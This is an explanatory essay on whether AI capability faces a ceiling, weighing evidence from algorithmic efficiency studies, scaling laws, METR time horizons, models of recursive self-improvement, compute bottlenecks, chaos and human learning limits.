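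They then used small training runs to extrapolate the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. They estimated that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels and 352 times as efficient at 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, added a factor of 3.7. All other changes added a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale, the switch to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of that total in orders of magnitude.

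This accounts for most of the 22,000, but the largest figures are extrapolations. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. If the trend changes in between, the estimate is wrong. The small-scale result is much more certain because Gundlach and colleagues measured most of it directly.

The finding is discouraging for a small fixed machine, because at 10¹⁶ FLOP the software progress of the whole period may amount to a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of better hardware. But a fixed machine can use more compute by running for longer. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes ten seconds to perform 10¹⁶ FLOP, and at full speed it would reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level, in about 150 days.

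Much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer with increasing compute, and that source of progress would end if every company had to keep its present chips forever. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that use a technique called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network is active at a time. The efficiency of these models relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as compute increases, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A past rate of 3 or 10 times a year is therefore a poor guide to what researchers would achieve on fixed hardware.

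*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is an AI system's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. If T is 1,000 units, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising A above 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases.

But the same work offers another explanation for the pattern. Compute was growing rapidly, so researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they would be useful there. If hardware were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they had. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because nobody has done AI research on fixed hardware for long.

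Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Such progress could continue on fixed hardware as long as developers kept finding or generating useful data. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid software-driven progress but not stop it.

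### Do current systems already use their chips well?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at the Allen Institute for AI, calls the Transformer, the main design in current AI, "close to physically optimal". He argues that smaller transistors speed up arithmetic, but fetching a number from memory or a distant part of a chip remains slow, and memory already takes up most of a chip's area. In his view, any useful system has to combine nearby pieces of information and also bring in relevant pieces from further away. A Transformer does the first with simple layers of arithmetic and the second with a mechanism called attention. Dettmers thinks these are about the simplest ways to do both jobs, and that changes to attention now bring very little improvement.

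He says much the same about inference, the running of a finished model for its users. There is essentially one best way to arrange the computers, and he expects the remaining improvements in data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. (He also argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, which is a separate point.)

Dan Fu disagreed a week later. He leads work at Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he points out that leading training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often achieve only about 20% of their chips' theoretical FLOP/s, and that inference often achieves less than 10%. He expects large gains from software tailored more closely to the hardware and from training with 4-bit numbers, which chips can process faster.

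A chip's peak arithmetic rate limits how much faster software can run by using the chip better. If training runs at 20% of the peak, perfect use would make it 5 times as fast. Inference at 5% of the peak could become 20 times as fast. These gains would save a company a great deal of money, but they are roughly one order of magnitude. Any larger gain would have to come from needing less arithmetic or from using a kind the chip can do faster.

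Slow memory can also keep utilisation low, and no kernel will remove that limit. Cannell estimates that a high-end chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but only about 10¹² memory operations. To produce the next piece of text for one user, a standard model has to read each of its parameters from memory and performs about two FLOP with each. At 10¹² reads per second, this comes to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.2% of the chip's peak. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it can use each parameter it reads 100 times and reach 20%. The low figures for inference may therefore partly reflect slow memory, the problem Dettmers emphasises.

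Dettmers and Fu could both be right about their measurements without showing how close current software is to the best possible program. Utilisation measures how busy a chip is, but a busy chip can be doing unnecessary work. For example, a program that multiplies large matrices by the school method could keep a chip fully occupied while performing many more multiplications than it needs. Dettmers doesn't measure how far the Transformer is from the optimum, and his argument covers only how a network moves and combines information, not what the network has learned or how other software uses it.

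His own research shows how much that other software can improve results without making the Transformer more efficient. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that solved about 0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing reported bugs in real programs. Dettmers noticed that the model often miscopied the names of functions. He added a search that matched each misspelt name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands always had their closing tags raised it to 14%. Further changes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that the much more powerful GPT-4o scored at the time.

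Some forecasts of larger gains depend on changing the chip as well as the software. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. He may be right, but a fixed machine can't get the part of that gain that comes from new chips.

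### Where Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude come from

Forethought estimates far more room for software improvement than any of these experiments suggests. It puts the compute that a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the training compute of GPT-6, still a future model when Forethought wrote in March 2025, at 10²⁹ FLOP. The GPT-6 figure assumes that the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Since the brain's figure is 10⁵ times smaller, Forethought concludes that software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

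Forethought's estimate then adds room for learning more efficiently than people do. Humans spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Their brains also have to meet biological constraints, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that better data and better algorithms could together add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. Forethought takes the midpoint, 12.

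Nearly every input to this estimate is a guess. Forethought's figure for the brain is at the bottom of Cannell's range for equivalent training on graphics chips, which runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the top of that range would reduce the first 5 orders of magnitude to 3. The brain figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's wiring before any individual started to learn. And the comparison is valid only if the model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP ends up about as capable as an educated person. If it is more capable, its training was less wasteful than the comparison suggests.

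The assumed training compute now looks too high. Companies often keep the real figures secret, but the trend in training compute allows a rough check. Cannell puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows by 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a leading model in December 2026 would take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and nobody would reach 10²⁹ before 2029. The gap to the brain would then be about 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the midpoint of Forethought's total would fall from 12 to about 10.

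The gap to the brain is still the better-supported part of the estimate, since people do learn with whatever compute a brain provides. No such example supports the additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. If software improved by the full 12 orders of magnitude, a developer could match the 10²⁹ FLOP model with 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in 100 seconds. The largest runs by Patel and Han used 100 times that much compute, and their models were still being tested on easy multiple-choice questions.

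Such a method may be possible, but evidence from SAT solvers and language models suggests that software gains shrink as compute falls. Forethought's calculation, by contrast, applies one multiplier at every scale. A large data centre might have most of the room for improvement that Forethought describes, while a single chip had only a small part of it.

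## Diminishing returns, and when they amount to a maximum

Whether diminishing returns mean that improvement is running out, as step 2 of the ceiling argument assumes, depends on the shape of the curve. Three shapes are common in work on AI. In logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, so each extra unit of compute adds less, but the total eventually passes any level. In a power law with a floor, a quantity such as the error rate falls more and more slowly towards a fixed value. An S-curve, which is typical of tests with a maximum score, rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens near the top.

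A single system can follow all three. Suppose a program transcribes old handwritten letters and makes 10 mistakes per page, 2 of them on words too smudged for anyone to read. The other 8 are avoidable, and each tenfold increase in compute halves their number. The program's rating rises by 100 points each time the avoidable mistakes halve. The program also takes an exam, on which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its odds of answering a question correctly by ten.

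| Compute (starting level = 1) | Rating | Mistakes per page | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 6 | 1% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 4 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 3 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 2.25 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 2.125 | 99.9% |

The rating grows with the logarithm of compute and has no maximum, but reaching 3,000 would take 10²⁰ times the starting compute. The number of mistakes falls as a power law toward a floor of 2. Someone who saw only the exam scores would report almost no progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, even though the avoidable mistakes halved at every step. The two limits in the table come from the smudges and the number of exam questions, and neither shows how good the program can get at reading legible handwriting.

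If the program had to run on a machine limited to 1,000 units of compute, its rating would stop at 1,300 unless someone found a better method. The hardware would cause this limit, and nobody could have predicted it from the shape of the curve.

### The scaling law for language models

Researchers have measured a power law with a floor in language models. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If it always assigned the correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss would be about 2.08. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

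In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited training text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calls it the irreducible error. (Chinchilla is the model that DeepMind built using these results.)

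Gundlach and colleagues give the 2022 constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with N = 10 billion parameters and D = 200 billion tokens of text, N^0.34 is about 2,512, so the size term is 406.4/2,512 = 0.162. D^0.28 is about 1,460, so the text term is 410.7/1,460 = 0.281. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.162 + 0.281 = 2.133. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for this model. The table shows the same calculation for larger models, also with 20 tokens per parameter.

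| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Text term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 |
| 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.912 |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.034 | 0.077 | 1.801 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above E, from 0.443 to 0.222 to 0.111. The pattern is the same as in the transcription example, but each halving here takes ten times as large an increase in compute.

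### How well do researchers know the floor?

The constants published in 2022 were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published formula did not fit the data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had biased the predictions. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected formula agreed with the results of the two other methods in the 2022 paper.

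*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the formula to the same data and gets E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2,143.62, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. For the 10-billion-parameter model, these constants give a loss of 2.130, almost the same as before. For the trillion-parameter model, they give 1.878 instead of 1.801. The earlier value of 1.801 is below the new floor of 1.817, which is the limit for any model under the new fit. Formulas that give nearly the same losses where researchers have data can therefore imply different limits on performance.

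Better fitting doesn't remove the uncertainty in extrapolating from training runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for formulas that matched each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit, then extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute they implied for the same loss. Some of this spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example, two formulas within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

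The form of the law is also in dispute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* calls the fit to the 2022 data "relatively poor" compared with more flexible statistical methods, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly predicts held-out results more accurately. The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* counted the models' parameters in three ways, and each time the compute-optimal ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

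### Why the irreducible error is no cap on ability

E is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "She opened a letter from her", the next word could be "mother", "bank" or "lawyer", and the earlier text may not settle which. A loss of 1.69 means typically giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 5.4. A model that reached this floor would predict the next token as well as the preceding text allows, which is far better than any person can.

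Loss is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill, so a model can improve greatly at one skill while its loss barely falls. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in a difficult argument, and a model goes from giving that token a probability of 1% to giving it 99%. The average loss falls by ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005, which is less than a 200th of the difference between the last two rows of the table.

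Finally, the law covers only pre-training. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Newsroom America reports that this has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The value of E does not limit how many programs or proofs a model can get right.

### Dettmers's argument from cost

The scaling law does support a different worry, that each further gain requires too many resources. In his December 2025 essay, Dettmers argues that in every field "linear progress needs exponential resources". His physical reason is that resources take up space and interfere with each other, so bringing more of them together becomes increasingly hard. His intellectual reason is that ideas within one field overlap, so a new one usually refines an old one and adds little. His example is particle physics, where individuals could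 once make progress alone, but experiments costing billions of dollars now mostly rule out theories.

Dettmers says AI escaped this problem for a while because graphics chips improved exponentially. If each step of progress takes ten times as much compute as the last, and compute becomes ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. If the price stops falling, a $1 billion step is followed by steps that cost $10 billion and $100 billion. He thinks the price has in effect stopped falling, because performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and later gains came from one-time features, such as circuits for 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He concluded that there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

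The compute needed for further progress does grow exponentially, at least when progress is measured by loss. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute under the 2022 constants and about 50 times as much under the 2026 refit. This growth doesn't set a maximum, because progress continues for as long as someone can pay for more compute. Where it stops depends on budgets, factories and electricity.

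Whether progress is linear also depends on the unit of measurement. In the transcription example, the same exponential increase in compute raises the rating linearly and the odds of a correct exam answer exponentially. We have to decide which score matters before deciding that progress is slow, and Dettmers doesn't name one.

### The forecast and the record

One way to check the forecast is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each model's horizon by fitting an S-curve that relates its success rate to task length, using tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a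 third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

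Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau after which meaningful improvements would stop, but they continued over the following year. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling is harder to judge. The one-year version ends in December 2026, with no sign of a slowdown so far, and the two-year version ends in December 2027. The forecast is also about what extra compute can achieve, whereas time horizons reflect better software too, so rapid progress doesn't prove that scaling alone still produces worthwhile gains.

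This record shows that the field as a whole was not close to a maximum on these tasks. But companies kept adding chips throughout, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain would have been possible with only the chips of 2025.

METR says it doesn't fit a levelling-off curve to the trend because it has seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. With only that early part, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off. A ceiling could therefore exist a little above present models without yet showing in the data.

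### How far to trust the time horizons

The rate of growth seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, including those from tasks where some people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remained untested.

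But multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passing through this range could account for part of any apparent acceleration. They cannot account for the most recent gains, which are well above 30 minutes, where Fithian found a nearly steady relationship between task length and difficulty.

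Ramez Naam objects that the tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

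If performance on real work were lower but grew just as fast, the objection would matter little to the ceiling argument, because at tenfold growth a year, a factor of 41 is a delay of about 19 months. Slower growth in real work is a more serious objection, but four months is a short period to judge from. METR itself warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that AI models do worse when tasks are messy.

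Epoch AI found a similar divide. It detected faster progress on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on answers that a computer can check. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up. The divide could be the start of an S-curve in skills that are hard to check, or the result of where companies have spent their effort.

### Would a machine that improves itself keep accelerating?

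Computer scientist Ed Felten disputed Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion in a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. Exponential increases in a machine's intelligence might likewise produce only linear increases in its skill at designing machines.

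He put this into a formula in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm. If a machine with an intelligence of 10 improves by 1 unit a year, it improves by 3 units a year at an intelligence of 1,000, and by only 6 at 1,000,000. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

Felten's example shows that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, but it doesn't produce a maximum, because T log T grows without limit. The chess evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so when Elo rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but nobody knows whether a machine's output of useful research grows more like its Elo rating or more like its odds. He agreed that we can't know for sure, though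 he thought steep diminishing returns very plausible.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the question in terms of a number that researchers can try to measure. This number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and slows if r is below 1.

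Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, after which the hardware can run two researchers. In the slowing case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so r is about 0.6. In the accelerating case, it takes 1.5 times as many, so r is about 1.7.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Slowing case | Accelerating case |
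|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| 4 | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns don't show which one applies. Even the slowing case has no maximum, since the doublings continue forever at ever longer intervals. Progress in that case can also be fast at first. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

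The accelerating case would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, which is impossible on a fixed machine, so r cannot stay above 1. If the best possible software is 1,024 times as efficient as today's, efficiency can double only ten times. After the tenth doubling, further research gains nothing, so r is zero. r will probably have fallen below 1 some time before that, because the last improvements are likely to be the hardest to find. Once r is below 1, progress slows, so efficiency over time follows an S-curve. The height of the curve depends on how much room for improvement there was at the start. The 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought guesses elsewhere would allow about 40 doublings.

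Estimates of r come from comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in research effort. Forethought cites Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data used in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for SAT solvers. More recently, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited.

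All these figures come from years when compute was growing, so they may include gains that researchers on fixed hardware would not get, such as much of the gain from the Transformer. Partly for this reason, Forethought lowers its estimate for fixed hardware from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2. That range includes both cases in the table.

### Could scarce compute for experiments block the loop?

AI systems that do research need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, for example when researchers choose experiments more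 carefully. If σ is below 1, it can't, just as a delivery company with ten vans gains little from hiring a thousand drivers.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the more companies increased compute per employee in response, the higher the estimate of σ. The result was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

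Useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated σ using the number of experiments a company could run at nearly full scale instead of its total research compute. By this measure, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

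The data don't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that their lower estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The higher estimate is based on somewhat better data but doesn't account for the growing size of experiments. Forethought argues that small experiments can often stand in for large ones, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

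If the pessimistic estimate is correct, effective research per month has an upper limit, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that growth can then explode only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. Even without an explosion, software would keep improving under their formula. For example, if its rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of its current quality, quality grows as the square of time. A shortage of experiments would delay software's approach to a fixed machine's ceiling but not lower it.

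Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, compute to run AI researchers, and compute to train their successors. Training runs can take months, although Forethought notes that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labour. In its model, better software lets the same chips do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model omits shortages of compute for training and experiments.

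METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which offers some evidence on whether experiments are a bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes the speed-up mostly to AI labour and notes that compute growth did not accelerate. He argues that the extra labour would have made little difference if experiments were a severe bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later, or progress could slow if it depends on methods that emerge only at larger scales.

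The evidence behind the doubling is hard for outsiders to assess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Davidson says it is still uncertain whether the feedback loop would keep accelerating progress on fixed compute. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if progress doesn't accelerate after that.

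## Limits set by the task and the available information

Better methods and larger computers can remove mistakes that come from poor reasoning or too little calculation, but not those that happen because nobody had the information to avoid them, such as misreading a word too smudged for anyone to make out. Statisticians call the error that remains irreducible error. On some tasks, it sets the same ceiling on performance for a brain, a phone and a data centre.

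Suppose a coin lands heads on 70% of tosses, and nothing about one toss gives a clue to the next. Someone who guesses heads on a fraction q of the tosses is right 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) of the time, which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. A supercomputer with data on a billion earlier tosses could do no better in the long run. A person who guesses heads on 70% of tosses, to match how often the coin lands heads, is right only 58% of the time, so people can perform below the limit even when the limit is low.

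The 70% ceiling depends on what the predictor can observe, so a better instrument can raise it even though a faster processor can't. If a high-speed camera recorded how the coin left the thumb, a computer might work out which side would land up, and the ceiling would be much higher. The error is irreducible only given the information available. The same is true of the floor in the scaling law for language models, which exists because earlier text doesn't determine the next word.

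### Chaos

Even much better instruments would do little to improve predictions of some systems. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present state grows exponentially, even if the system follows exact laws with no randomness. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith uses chaos to explain why even unlimited data might not make the future predictable.

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the position of a drifting buoy to within a kilometre, and the error in the forecast doubles every day. If the first measurement is off by 1 metre, the error after ten days is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 metres, so the forecast is useful for about ten days. An instrument a thousand times more precise starts with an error of 1 millimetre. That error takes about ten days to grow to a metre and another ten to reach a kilometre, so the better instrument extends the useful forecast by only about ten days.

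| Error in the first measurement | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10 days |
| 1 millimetre | 20 days |
| 1 micrometre | 30 days |
| 1 nanometre | 40 days |
| 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 43 days |

A forecast for a whole year would need an initial measurement with an error about 10¹¹⁰ times smaller than a kilometre, which is physically meaningless. A faster computer finishes the calculation sooner but starts from the same measurement. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic also double with each day of the forecast, so each extra day requires one more binary digit of precision.

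Chaos limits detailed forecasts, but an agent often has other ways to reach its goal. The owner of a motorized buoy can measure its position every morning and steer it back into place without predicting anything six weeks ahead. Chaos also gives no reason to think that people forecast nearly as well as the limit allows, since nobody can calculate ten days of ocean currents in their head.

### Chollet's conversion ratio

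In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, François Chollet argued that intelligence itself has a limit, calling it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where any further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. He wrote that smart individuals "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet", which implies that they are fairly close.

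In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knew and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill alone is a poor measure because, as ARC Prize points out, developers can produce it with unlimited training data. On Chollet's definition, someone who learns a card game in three rounds is more intelligent than a program that needed a million rounds to play equally well, if both started with the same knowledge.

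Such a ratio has a maximum because each piece of experience contains a limited amount of information. Suppose a learner must find which of 1,024 equally likely rules governs a game, and each trial gives a yes or no. One answer can at best halve the number of remaining rules, so even a perfect learner needs ten trials on average. A learner that needs 12 is at 83% of the maximum, so no redesign could make it more than 1.2 times as efficient.

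The maximum also depends on what the learner knows in advance. If it knows that only 16 of the rules ever occur, it needs four trials instead of ten. Towell bases an objection on the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, no learning method is best across all possible problems, so a method can be close to optimal only for a particular range of them. Towell thinks human learning suits the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small social group, and may be far from optimal for others.

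Nobody has measured how close people are to the greatest possible learning efficiency. In support of Chollet, Towell cites the human score of about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. But that score is the share of puzzles people solve, not how close they are to that limit, and Chollet built the puzzles around knowledge that people already have. Forethought's estimate of how much software could improve assumes nearly the opposite, that learning could become several orders of magnitude more efficient than it is in people. There is no direct evidence for that assumption either.

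Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages in processing speed, working memory and perfect recall, but he doesn't count these as intelligence, and he thinks people can mostly get them from external tools. In the rule-finding game, a machine that needs the same ten trials as a person might finish them in a millisecond. Chollet could therefore be right about the ratio even if machines far outperform people. Performance would have a ceiling near human ability only if tools and teamwork let people match the machines' advantages.

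### Can people get the same advantages from tools and teams?

Towell thinks a notebook increases how much people can store but not how much they can consider at once, which he puts at about seven items. If the notebook held 500 variables, there would be about 1,500 trillion groups of seven to check. At one per second, checking them all would take about 47 million years and would still miss any pattern that appears only when eight or more variables are considered together.

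His example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which depends on how all the protein's parts affect each other at once. Biologists worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers and other modern scientific tools, and AlphaFold solved it. But AlphaFold is also a tool that people made, so the example counts against Chollet only if human ability means what people can do without AI.

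Smith replies on Noahpinion that two things limit any human collaboration: the patterns one member can grasp, and what that member can explain to the others. One of his examples is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If such a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows how the company makes mirrors this smooth, because the knowledge consists of many small techniques spread among employees who are often unaware of using them. He suggests that an AI system could record everything the workers in such a factory do, combine the techniques and quickly propose improvements.

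Smith also suspects that parts of nature follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain. He cites language as evidence, because researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it and made little progress, but language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating the principles. He wonders whether economies or turbulent air behave similarly, and says that Chollet is wrong if they do.

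Language is a good example, but the other cases are guesses. The Zeiss example also partly supports Chollet, since a human group made the mirrors without any member understanding the whole process. The group can't pass its knowledge on quickly, though. Smith doesn't reject Chollet's ratio, and he allows that people may already be near the maximum at finding patterns in sparse data or choosing where to have lunch. He disagrees with Chollet about how much of a computer's speed and memory a group of people can replace.

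### Forecasting political events

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most testable claim that people are near a limit, because they name both a task and a human standard. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, they argue that few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where human limitations let AI far surpass people. They think many other tasks have a high irreducible error, and that people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

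The best-known forecasting scores come from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50, and an oracle who is always certain and always right scores 100. Members of the public average 62.8. The best AI systems score 68.8, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, score 68.9. Harford observes that all three groups are much closer to guesswork than to perfection.

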